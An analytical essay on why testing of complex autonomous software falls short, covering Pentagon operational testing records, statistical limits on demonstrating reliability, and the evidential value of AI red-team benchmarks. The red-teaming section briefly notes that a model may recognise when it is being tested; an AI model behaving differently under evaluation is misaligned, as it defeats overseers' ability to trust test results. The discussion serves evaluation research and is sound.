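# Institutional Capacity and Technique as Limits on Testing Complex Autonomous Software

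## How governments test software before relying on it

Governments buy software that lives depend on, and they test it before giving it to users. The US Department of Defense has extensive records of these tests because since 1983 Congress has required an independent office inside the Pentagon to judge them and report. Some systems still reach users badly tested, either because no adequate method existed or because the organization had a method but did not fund, staff or carry it out. Knowing which failure is more common also matters outside the military, for instance to anyone relying on the tests that AI companies run on their models before release.

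Testers divide their work into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, the developer or someone acting for it looks for faults and checks the system against its specifications. Operational testing has typical users run the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the Air Force's traditional sequence, in which developmental testing comes first and a system that fails operational testing goes back to it. This order saves money because, as DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* points out, a fault costs more to fix the later it is found.

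### One weapon from test plan to production

The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), built by Northrop Grumman, is a command network for air defense. Its software links radars and launchers so that the radar of one Patriot missile unit can guide interceptors fired by another, according to the think tank CSIS's *Army Falls Behind Schedule on IBCS Development*. The Army had spent roughly $2.7 billion on development by early 2022, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *US Army's delayed battle command system begins operational testing* (2022).

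In the United States, testing an autonomous weapon starts with a test and evaluation master plan. The program office, meaning the officials who manage the purchase, writes the plan, which sets out the thresholds the system must reach and the decisions that depend on them. Operational testing of a major program cannot begin until the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the plans for it in writing, including the projected funding. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the program pays for the test from its own budget, so the people funding the test also have the most to lose from a bad result.

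The agency developing a weapon normally runs or manages its developmental tests, according to GAO, the audit body of Congress. For IBCS, these tests took place in January 2016 and included missile flights and a search for cyber weaknesses. From March to May, the Army ran a limited user test with two more flights and trials in which real equipment received simulated inputs. DOT&E judged the software "neither mature nor stable" and noted that operators could attempt only basic missions, partly because of the software and partly because they lacked training on the new equipment. Defense News' *Army falls behind with new anti missile command system* (2017) reports that workstations slowed down or stopped and that operators could not coordinate properly with the authorities who identify targets and approve engagements. The system had to abort every six to eight hours on average, according to Breaking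 Defense.

The Army postponed the production decision, and Northrop Grumman redid the user interface. Software deficiencies then also delayed the full operational test from the fall of 2021 to January 2022. Defense Daily reported that a month before the test began, the Army awarded a production contract worth up to $1.4 billion for as many as 160 systems. Congress allows limited early production, called "low-rate" production, before initial operational testing is complete, but forbids production beyond that stage.

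Soldiers operated IBCS for ten months at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, in a trial run by the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the service's own test agency. They worked through a range of attack and defense scenarios, according to Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman IBCS air and missile defence system complete key test phase*. By law, the contractor's employees may not help conduct such a test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, then evaluated the results in a classified report, which informed the full-rate production decision of April 2023, according to its *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. Acquisition officials make that decision, and DOT&E advises them but has no veto.

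### Why Congress created the test office

Before 1983, the Pentagon's head of testing reported to the under secretary who was also responsible for developing the weapons. In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, Asman (1983) quoted a congressional staffer who likened the department to students who write and grade their own exams. The watchdog group POGO, in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, cites two notorious failures as reasons for the law that changed this arrangement. The M16 rifle malfunctioned in soldiers' hands in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, failed in tests.

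Part of the trouble with the Sergeant York was how the Pentagon reported its test results to Congress. *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (Conahan, 1983), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate committee considering the bill, reports that the Army's own test agency had identified several limitations, including that electronic noise could disrupt the gun, but the Pentagon's data sheet for Congress left them out.

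Most of Conahan's examples concern other weapons, and the failures are of different kinds. Some tests lacked equipment. The Pentagon had simulators for 61 percent of the surface-to-air missile radars that its aircraft might face, 27 percent of the airborne intercept radars and none of the airborne jammers. The Air Force approved new B-52 bomber electronics for production in July 1979, started operational testing eleven months later with only a few of the simulators it needed, and continued when some of those malfunctioned. The Navy's testers did find problems with the F/A-18 fighter, including a lack of range in the attack role, and recommended against approving it for service use. The Navy recommended full production anyway, saying it had corrected the problems or would.

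The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent office (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), and the *Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1984* (U.S. Congress, 1983) made the measure law in September 1983.

### What the office can approve and what it cannot stop

The President appoints the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from civilian life, and the Senate confirms the appointment. Under the charter in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the director may speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's clearance, send observers to operational tests, and see any record the work requires. The director approves operational test plans and decides how many units of a major new system the program must buy for testing. The director's only role in developmental testing is to give advice. The office supervises the programs on its oversight list, which had 173 entries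 after the Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025.

A program cannot move to full-rate production until Congress has received the director's report, but the report does not have to be favorable. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), an audit of the office based on 13 weapons, lists three that went into full production after an unfavorable report. The M1A2 tank's turret moved without a command, and its machine gun fired by accident. Joint STARS, a surveillance aircraft, had met 18 of its 71 performance criteria. The C-17 transport had immature software and had missed its goals for dropping paratroopers.

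Congress narrowed the test office's power of approval in December 2025. Section 218 of that year's defense act, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, creates an alternative pathway for programs that exempts them from needing a master plan or an initial operational test. The office sees all their raw data and judges whether it is sufficient, but may not require a particular test or approve one in advance. The act's definition of a covered program includes those "relating to software and covered hardware" that start after its enactment, though War on the Rocks describes the pathway as available to certain software programs but not guaranteed. A successor to IBCS might therefore not go through the same sequence as IBCS.

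### Three verdicts and a second set of eyes

The test office judges a system mainly on whether it is effective, suitable and survivable. A system is *effective* if representative users can accomplish the mission with it in the environment and against the threats planned for it. It is *suitable* if a unit can keep it in satisfactory use in the field, which covers reliability, maintenance, safety and working with other equipment. It is *survivable* if it and its crew can withstand attack, which for software mostly means cyberattack. The survivability judgment grew out of live-fire testing, which Congress added in 1986 after unrealistic trials of the Bradley armored vehicle. In the 2016 trials of IBCS, the frequent aborts counted against suitability and the operators' trouble coordinating counted against effectiveness.

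The director must also state whether the testing was adequate, meaning sufficient to support an evaluation. Testing can be adequate even if it shows that the system is bad. Inadequate testing may leave questions unanswered, as with Joint STARS, where the office could not resolve two of the three main effectiveness issues.

GAO and the inspectors general, who are auditors inside the departments, review tests that others run, and they more often explain why the testing fell short. In November 1982 the Pentagon's inspector general examined Air Force tests of electronic warfare systems costing $9.5 billion and concluded that the tests had too many shortcomings to give valid results. According to Conahan, the inspector general blamed incomplete criteria, poor facilities, too little equipment, and tests that were too narrow and too short. A rule also bars a system's own contractors from advising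 on its testing, and the inspector general reviews each waiver the director grants.

### The capacity claim and its rivals

Four of the inspector general's causes look like a lack of resources and planning. *Institutional capacity* is the money, staff, test assets, time, data access and authority that an organization needs to carry out testing. *Technique* is the set of methods by which a test yields valid evidence about a system. A *capacity shortfall* occurs when an organization has a known method available but does not fund, staff or carry it out. A *technique shortfall* occurs when no known method could provide the evidence at any realistic cost. The four causes fit the capacity claim, which is that most bad testing of complex software results from capacity shortfalls.

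The Air Force's problem in testing AI was in good part a lack of infrastructure. Much of what the National Academies committee recommends (recording data in the field, monitoring models, retraining them, simulating rare cases) is already practice at companies that build self-driving cars. The committee and the test office, DOT&E, also describe real limits of technique, but these don't settle whether technique is what limits testing. The committee wrote that the Air Force's established test processes were not designed for AI and software "and consequently fail", and that a deployed AI model is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data. DOT&E concedes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible".

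Others blame incentives. GAO's *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation* (1979), based on a 1978 review of six weapons, attributes inadequate testing to expense, difficulty and time, but also to a belief that bad results could jeopardize or delay the program. Senator William Roth, a sponsor of the 1983 law, told a hearing that a weapon project "creates a momentum of its own" (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested*, 2019). If Roth was right, a larger test budget would change little, because program managers would still avoid tests that could threaten their programs.

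Some critics think extensive testing before fielding isn't worth the money and delay. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 1993 that the test office was getting in the way of acquisition reform, and in 1995 a House committee recommended abolishing it. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon has defended the recent cuts as a way to save money. Delay also leaves soldiers with the older weapon while they wait, and a software maker can often patch a fault after delivery. Service officials told GAO in 1997 that many of the extra tests were unnecessary, or unrealistic given the resources they had. GAO disagreed, finding that the tests had consistently reduced uncertainty before production in the 13 cases it studied. That is a real benefit, but no one can put a dollar value on it to compare with the cost of testing.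 The office's defenders were no more exact about its value. Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a Senate speech against abolition, credits the office with saving lives and billions of dollars, mainly on the word of two defense secretaries.

### A rule for sorting failures

A case of bad testing is a capacity shortfall if a known method would have produced the evidence had someone funded it and carried it out, and a technique shortfall if no known method would have. Two other situations are common enough to need their own categories. In one, the software was not ready to test, and funding a better trial would have helped little. In the other, testers found and reported the fault, but officials fielded the system anyway.

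In a hypothetical case, a navy buys software that tracks small boats around a harbor, and in service the software loses track of some of them whenever more than forty are in view. This fault can belong in any of the four categories, depending on what happened beforehand.

| What happened before fielding | Category |
|---|---|
| The plan called for sixty boats, and the program paid for twelve | Capacity shortfall |
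| Sixty boats took part without trouble, because the fault also needs a rare mix of haze and radar clutter that no affordable set of trials would have been likely to hit | Technique shortfall |
| The software crashed every hour, so the testers called off the sixty-boat trial | Not ready to test |
| The testers saw the software lose boats and reported it, and the navy fielded it unchanged | Known and ignored |

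The rule distinguishes limits of capacity from limits of technique fairly well, but it is poor at distinguishing capacity from incentives. A program that could not afford sixty boats and one whose managers did not want to test against them leave the same gap in the record. Only evidence about motive can distinguish the two, and test reports seldom contain it. Deciding what counts as a "realistic cost" also takes judgment. In 1983 the Navy had no aerial target that could imitate a supersonic missile skimming the sea. Engineers could presumably have built one, but applying the rule requires judging whether the cost would have been realistic.

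A test prevents harm only if someone plans and funds it, someone carries it out, it can detect the fault, and someone with authority acts on the result. Too little institutional capacity prevents the test from being planned, funded or carried out, and inadequate technique prevents it from detecting the fault. If the software isn't ready, the test usually can't be carried out in full, and if officials ignore the result, the test doesn't prevent harm.

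All four held for the Javelin, a shoulder-fired antitank missile covered in GAO's 1997 audit. The test office required troops to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. The C-17 had a more mixed outcome. The Air Force thought a mass parachute drop was unnecessary before full production, but the test office insisted on one. The trial showed that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could collapse the parachutes. Full production went ahead, but the Army withheld its approval for mass drops from C-17s in close formation, so the result still protected the paratroopers.

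## Mathematical limits on what testing can show

A program can fund and complete every test in its plan and still field software with a serious fault if the fault appears rarely enough. The strongest argument against the capacity claim rests on this fact. No realistic amount of testing would provide enough evidence about the failures people fear most, so a rich, well-staffed test organization would do little better than a poor one.

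### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and testers run it *n* times, with each trial independent of the others. A single trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a perfect record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians conventionally stop crediting luck once its probability falls to 5 percent, which gives the equation

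(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit is 3 percent after 100 failure-free trials, 1 in 10,000 after about 30,000, and 1 in 100,000 after about 300,000. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and testers need over 50 percent more trials to make the same claim.

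*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

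The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during testing. If the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers and the company wants an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it, the test would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

### Software that must almost never fail

Civil aviation requires much higher reliability, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

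*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test software to this standard. It assumes that the software receives a stream of inputs and has the same small probability of failing on each one. It also treats the software as a black box, so testers see the outputs but not the code. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, over 1.1 million years to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies side by side would wait 114 years. Testing would take even longer if the failure probability changed during the flight, because testers would have to estimate it for each stage.

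Developers repair the faults they find, and reliability growth models extrapolate from the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. Under this model, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

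Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the only way they see to rule that out is another long run without failures.

They also asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. If the failure rate is constant and the test resembles real use, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and reaching even odds of a billion more requires a billion hours of testing. Prior knowledge can improve the odds, but when the target is much longer than the test, nearly all the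 confidence has to come from that knowledge. A tester who can run the program for only a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million more must more or less believe in those odds before starting.

Engineers make very reliable hardware from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts. Some hoped to do the same with software, but separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs. In one such design, separate teams write three versions, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

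Testing can't establish independence at these levels either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and testers who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability about 300-fold.

Standards bodies have known about the problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini report that aviation guidance set no numerical reliability requirement for software because no available method could measure reliability with enough confidence. The guidance prescribed good development practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

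Software can be reliable even when testing cannot show that it is. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990, but engineers could not have demonstrated that reliability before the switches had been in use for years.

### What autonomy adds

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Such a sample is easier to arrange for an autopilot, whose inputs are a known set of sensor readings, than for a vehicle that must find its own way through a town. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the lack of a human in continuous control as the central difficulty, because the software must observe, decide and act by itself in every condition it meets. Twenty features that may be present or absent, such as rain, glare or a parked truck, produce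 over a million possible conditions.

Testers usually handle large numbers of combinations with designed experiments, testing a well-chosen selection and interpolating between the results. This works for an aircraft because its performance mostly changes smoothly, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the region near the speed of sound. Machine learning models, which derive their rules from examples, can produce a completely different output when the input changes slightly. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), in most cases no theory predicts where this will happen. Designed experiments therefore tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is.

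The same guidebook, issued in February 2025, calls traditional comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance. To find the worst cases, testers search for failures one test at a time, using each result to choose the next. The existing tools for this kind of search need an accredited simulated environment, which is one formally accepted as accurate enough for the purpose.

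A record of failure-free trials applies only to the version tested, so strictly speaking *n* returns to zero when the software changes. To keep claiming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a company that updates a model every month would need 30,000 new trials each month, unless it can show that the update did not change the relevant behavior. Engineers can often see which parts of a conventional program a change affects, but retraining can alter a machine learning model's behavior anywhere, and some models continue to learn while in use.

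The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the procedures for operational testing of AI, is the clearest official admission that methods are lacking. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and images, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department intends to add them when test procedures for them "mature".

A missing procedure is different from a mathematical limit, and the Department of Defense attributes the difficulty of testing to more than technique. Its guidebook on autonomy lists thirteen specific challenges, including infrastructure and personnel as well as black-box components and test coverage. The guidebook also describes nearly thirty methods for dealing with them, which would require funding and staff.

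### What a clean red-team result proves

AI companies often test a model by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make it produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for concluding from such a test that a model is safe. The test must have enough trials to separate a real difference from chance. Its prompts must represent those the model will receive in use. And the model's good behavior must extend beyond the prompts in the test, since a model can learn to refuse certain phrasings without becoming safer.

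AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4 percent chance (0.999^520) of giving no harmful answers on the whole benchmark. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 94.9 percent, so a clean result is hardly any evidence against that rate. At 1 in 100, the chance is only 0.5 percent, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. By Kaur's calculation, a clean run on AdvBench supports an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the rate of harmful answers, or about 1 in 174.

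These figures treat the prompts as independent, but benchmarks often contain many variations on one template. If a benchmark had 25 variations of each template, and the model's responses to variations of the same template were only slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

The second condition is harder to meet because more prompts don't help. If the test leaves out a kind of request that users often make, a clean result sets no limit on the harm from it. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison shows only that these benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, and their designers never intended them to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large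 public collection of attacks to check them against. Also, if a model recognizes when it is being tested, its test results can't be assumed to hold in use.

Skilled attackers can get much more out of a few trials. Suppose an expert's campaign of attacks succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A benchmark that had to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much. These percentages are illustrative, and a laboratory can use this reasoning only if it knows the real ones. To estimate the success rate against dangerous models, it has to try the campaign on a model it knows to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

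### Expensive tests and impossible ones

Some of these sample sizes are large but feasible. To keep the probability of a false pass below 5 percent at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need 29,956 independent prompts. A computer can easily send that many to a model, but someone still has to write varied prompts and arrange for the answers to be judged. Benchmarks with 520 prompts are too small for this purpose, but they could have been made larger. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an illustrative ceiling on what is feasible. If none of those trials produced harm, the result would support an upper limit of about 1 in 33,000 on the harm rate.

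Driving the 275 million miles is also a matter of money, since 10,000 cars could cover them in 46 days. Aviation would require 3 billion clean flight hours, which 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would need 342 years to complete. By the sorting rule, the missing evidence is a technique shortfall for the aircraft and probably a capacity shortfall for the benchmark. The cars fall somewhere between, depending on what counts as a realistic cost and whether the software stays the same long enough to finish the test.

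A lower reliability requirement also reduces the evidence needed from testing. British nuclear guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, allow no claim that safety-critical software has a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands, and plants rely on separate safety mechanisms for the rest. Showing that rate takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. An emergency shutdown system seldom has to act, so testers may be able to simulate emergencies far faster than real ones would occur. Butler and Finelli accept this exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for ultra-high reliability. They add that real-time control systems are rarely this slow.

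The corresponding design for AI is runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a machine learning model and switches control to a simpler, more dependable program when the model appears untrustworthy. The Department of Defense notes in its AI guidebook that this can make a system much more robust but gives testers more to check. They have to establish that the monitor detects problems in time, that the handover works, and that the simpler program can do the job.

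A developer's past record gives limited assurance about its next project. If a company has succeeded in all of its *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about its methods, the probability that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a probability of 92 percent. There is also no good measure of how similar two software projects are. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not dramatically.

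Mathematical proof avoids the sampling problem because a proof can cover every possible input. But it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they could not yet do so for any. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only for systems designed with proof in mind.

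The Department of Defense now advises testers that formal methods can sometimes be used to prove limits on a trained model's worst errors. Proof suits a component with a precise specification, such as a rule that a drone must stay inside a boundary, but nobody has an equally precise specification for recognizing a pedestrian.

Simulation can supply millions of trials cheaply, but the results apply to the real world only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. Checking that resemblance requires real-world data, which are scarcest for the rare conditions that make simulation attractive. A good simulator can also take years to build, as the F-35 fighter's did.

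The remaining option is to learn from use. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. The formula for a clean record suggests how a staged release might work. If a fleet has run without a failure and its operator extends its total experience by a tenth, the chance of completing the next stage without a failure is 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. The operator can pause after each stage and decide whether to continue. This is reasonable when the first failure would be tolerable, but it does not protect against a first failure that would be catastrophic.

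Staged release needs people to watch the system, access to field data, and someone with the authority to withdraw the system. Simulators and proofs need money and specialists. Each method avoids part of the mathematical limit by using more institutional capacity, so an organization that lacks capacity will reach the limit much sooner.

### Common faults need few trials

By the same arithmetic, a frequent fault takes little testing to find. The table gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to rule out each failure rate with 95 percent confidence. The car figures are from Kalra and Paddock and the prompt figures are from Kaur; the other two rows apply the 3/*n* bound.

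| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| An air defense network that aborts every 8 hours | 24 hours |
| A harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 | 299 prompts |
| A harmful answer to 1 prompt in 10,000 | 29,956 prompts |
| Reported car crashes at the human rate | 1.6 million miles (1 month with 100 cars) |
| Road deaths at the human rate | 275 million miles (12.5 years with 100 cars) |
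| An aircraft control failure every billion hours | 3 billion hours (342 years with 1,000 aircraft) |

The first row is close to the record of IBCS, the Army's air defense network, in its 2016 trials. Anyone who ran it realistically for a day would very probably have seen an abort. The limits of statistics are no excuse for missing a fault like that, or for skipping the trial in which it would have appeared. The mathematical argument that no one can certify an airliner's software by flying it doesn't explain why the Air Force started testing its B-52 electronics in 1980 with only a few of the simulators it needed.

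Kaur reviewed nine public documents about AI models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Readers need both numbers to calculate even the simplest limit. The laboratories already have them, so mathematical limits don't explain the poor reporting.

The hardest cases are faults that are rare overall but nearly certain in one situation. The imaginary harbor software that loses track of boats when more than forty are in view might fail in one hour out of 10,000, because the harbor is seldom that crowded. Random sampling would probably miss the fault, but a tester who thought of crowding would find it in an afternoon. Whether missing it counts as a shortfall of technique depends on whether competent testers could have thought of crowding beforehand.

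In conventional software, the specification and the code often suggest where to look for failures. The Department of Defense regards even older AI, whose rules people wrote by hand, as ordinary software that standard methods can test. With machine learning, the situations in which the system fails may be scattered among those in which it works, for no reason that a person would recognize. The argument that technique is the bottleneck is therefore much stronger for learned models than for a system like IBCS.

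## The Pentagon test office's yearly adequacy counts

Even a frequent fault is found only if someone runs a realistic trial. DOT&E's yearly count of how many of the tests it evaluated were adequate is the nearest thing to a survey of how often such trials are run. It also lists the reasons the other tests fell short. About a third fall short in a typical year, mostly because someone did not run or finish a known kind of test.

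### How the office grades a test

The grade depends heavily on the test plan. Before approving a plan, the office checks that the test will produce the data needed for a credible evaluation, expose typical users to realistic threats, and use equipment like the production version. It also checks that the test has enough funding, assesses survivability properly, and includes a way to validate any simulations. In the introduction to its fiscal 2015 report, DOT&E treats testing as adequate when it provides enough information to characterize a weapon's performance across the scenarios in which the services themselves expect to use it.

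DOT&E's *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016) recommends a statistical method, power analysis, for deciding how much testing is enough. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a shortfall of a given size. For example, a missile might be required to hit 90 percent of its targets but actually hit 70 percent. If testers accept at most a 5 percent risk of failing a missile that meets the requirement, a ten-shot test would detect this shortfall 35 percent of the time, and a twenty-shot test would detect it 76 percent of the time.

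Under DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs these tests, testers must meet every requirement of the approved plan, and the office must agree to any change. If testers lose or fail to collect required data, the test is incomplete unless the office waives the requirement. The office then analyzes the data separately from the service's own test agency and grades the testing as adequate, partially adequate or not adequate.

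In its annual report, DOT&E counts the grades in the evaluations it published during the fiscal year, which ends on September 30. It excludes evaluations without a grade, as it did with five in fiscal 2021. A weapon can appear more than once because the office may publish an early evaluation and a fuller one later.

### About two-thirds adequate every year

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rated testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations (62 percent), partially adequate in 6 and not adequate in 4. It called this result comparable to the previous nine years. The figures for those years in its fiscal 2024 report add up to 280 evaluations, with testing adequate in 185 (66 percent), partially adequate in 65 and not adequate in 30. The table's 2016–2020 row is the totals minus the later years.

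| Fiscal year | Adequate | Partially or not adequate | Share adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 109 | 60 | 64% |
| 2021 | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 2022 | 21 | 7 | 75% |
| 2023 | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| 2024 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 2025 | 16 | 10 | 62% |

The 62 percent figure is exact for the 2025 evaluations but only a rough estimate of the usual rate in Pentagon testing. If evaluations are independent and the underlying rate is stable, a result of 16 out of 26 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate from 43 to 78 percent. Every annual figure since 2016 falls within that range, so the 2025 result cannot establish that testing has improved or worsened. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would require about 360 evaluations, which would take 14 years at the 2025 pace. The 280 earlier evaluations give a range of 60 to 71 percent.

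The share of tests graded adequate varied less over the five most recent years than chance alone would usually produce, so there is no trend to explain. The office did give its worst grade more often in 2024 and 2025, to 10 of 54 evaluations (19 percent), compared with 24 of 252 (10 percent) in the previous eight years. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and differences like it can turn up by chance when someone searches a table for patterns.

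### Sorting the six causes

DOT&E gives six causes for the partial and failing grades of fiscal 2025. The table applies the sorting rule to each of them.

| Stated cause | Category |
|---|---|
| No operational testing before early fielding | Capacity |
| Tested system unlike the fielded one | Capacity, or not ready to test |
| Shortfalls in carrying out the test | Capacity, or not ready to test |
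| Too little data for rigorous analysis | Usually capacity |
| Inadequate simulation | Capacity or technique |
| Unrealistic testing because of limited ranges or instruments | Capacity or technique |

Early fielding, which means giving a weapon to military units before its operational testing is complete, may well be the most common cause of inadequate evaluations. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported that six of the seven evaluations that fell short concerned programs that had not completed operational testing before fielding. A year later, it attributed "a large fraction" of adequacy problems to the same cause. These are capacity shortfalls under the rule because the method existed but nobody had finished applying it. But the programs may have lacked time or willingness, so more money might not have helped.

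The law also makes such grades more likely. If the Pentagon decides to field a major weapon before the full-rate production decision, *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the director to report as soon as practicable afterward, so the director has to grade whatever testing has taken place. A low grade in that situation reflects a decision to accept risk, which might be reasonable if soldiers need the weapon urgently.

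DOT&E's short list of causes doesn't distinguish between the different reasons a test can fall short. A program may test a prototype to save money or because the production version does not exist yet, or it may update the software between testing and fielding. A trial can end early because range time runs out or because the system keeps breaking down. Too little data usually means that testers ran too few trials or failed to record them properly, and better-resourced testers can fix both problems.

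Inadequate simulation could reflect a limit of either capacity or technique. If nobody pays for the live trials needed to validate a simulation, the limit is capacity. But sometimes the simulation has to represent an enemy weapon about which little is known. DOT&E reports that recent Navy programs for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models to test against that the intelligence agencies had validated. More money would probably produce more models, but it can't guarantee knowledge of a rival's newest missile.

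The limits of test ranges are just as hard to classify. DOT&E's *FY 2020 Annual Report* states that the Pentagon had no operationally realistic way to test systems in space. Testers lacked a method partly because nobody had bought the equipment for one. According to the report, the Pentagon planned to spend nearly $100 billion on space assets over its multiyear budget plan, but less than 1 percent of space acquisition funding on test infrastructure. The gap counts as a limit of capacity rather than technique if a test range in orbit could be built at a realistic cost.

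A lack of technique can also be temporary. In 2020 the office judged the available tools inadequate for cyber tests of specialized communications, such as those in aircraft transponders and industrial control systems. By 2022 it had seen Army, Navy and Air Force teams test systems that do not use the internet's standard protocol. Once some teams can run such tests, other programs' failure to run them looks more like a lack of capacity.

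DOT&E didn't report how many tests each of the six causes affected in 2025, so simulation problems could have affected anywhere from one test to eight. It did count causes in fiscal 2021, when eight evaluations fell short. Five had inadequate cyber testing, three had problems with the accuracy or validation of simulations, and two left out the most challenging threats or portrayed a threat wrongly. Some evaluations had more than one of these problems.

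DOT&E attributed the cyber failures to narrow coverage, too little data on how attacks would affect the mission, and a lack of funding. The test plans it approved that year had similar limitations. Some of the teams playing the attackers lacked advanced techniques or enough time, and some tests lacked equipment as basic as data connection cables. Those are problems of capacity, but testers also had to avoid some attacks that might endanger people or compromise live networks. More money solves that problem only if someone can build a realistic copy of the network to attack instead.

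### Plans rejected for lack of resources

The office's decisions on plans give clearer evidence about resources than its grades do, because it makes those decisions before bad luck or breakdowns can affect the test. In fiscal 2025 it approved all but one test plan and one master plan. It rejected those two because they lacked the resources to verify, validate and accredit the simulations they relied on. Testers knew how to do this work, but the programs had not provided for it, so in at least these two cases the problem with simulation was a lack of capacity.

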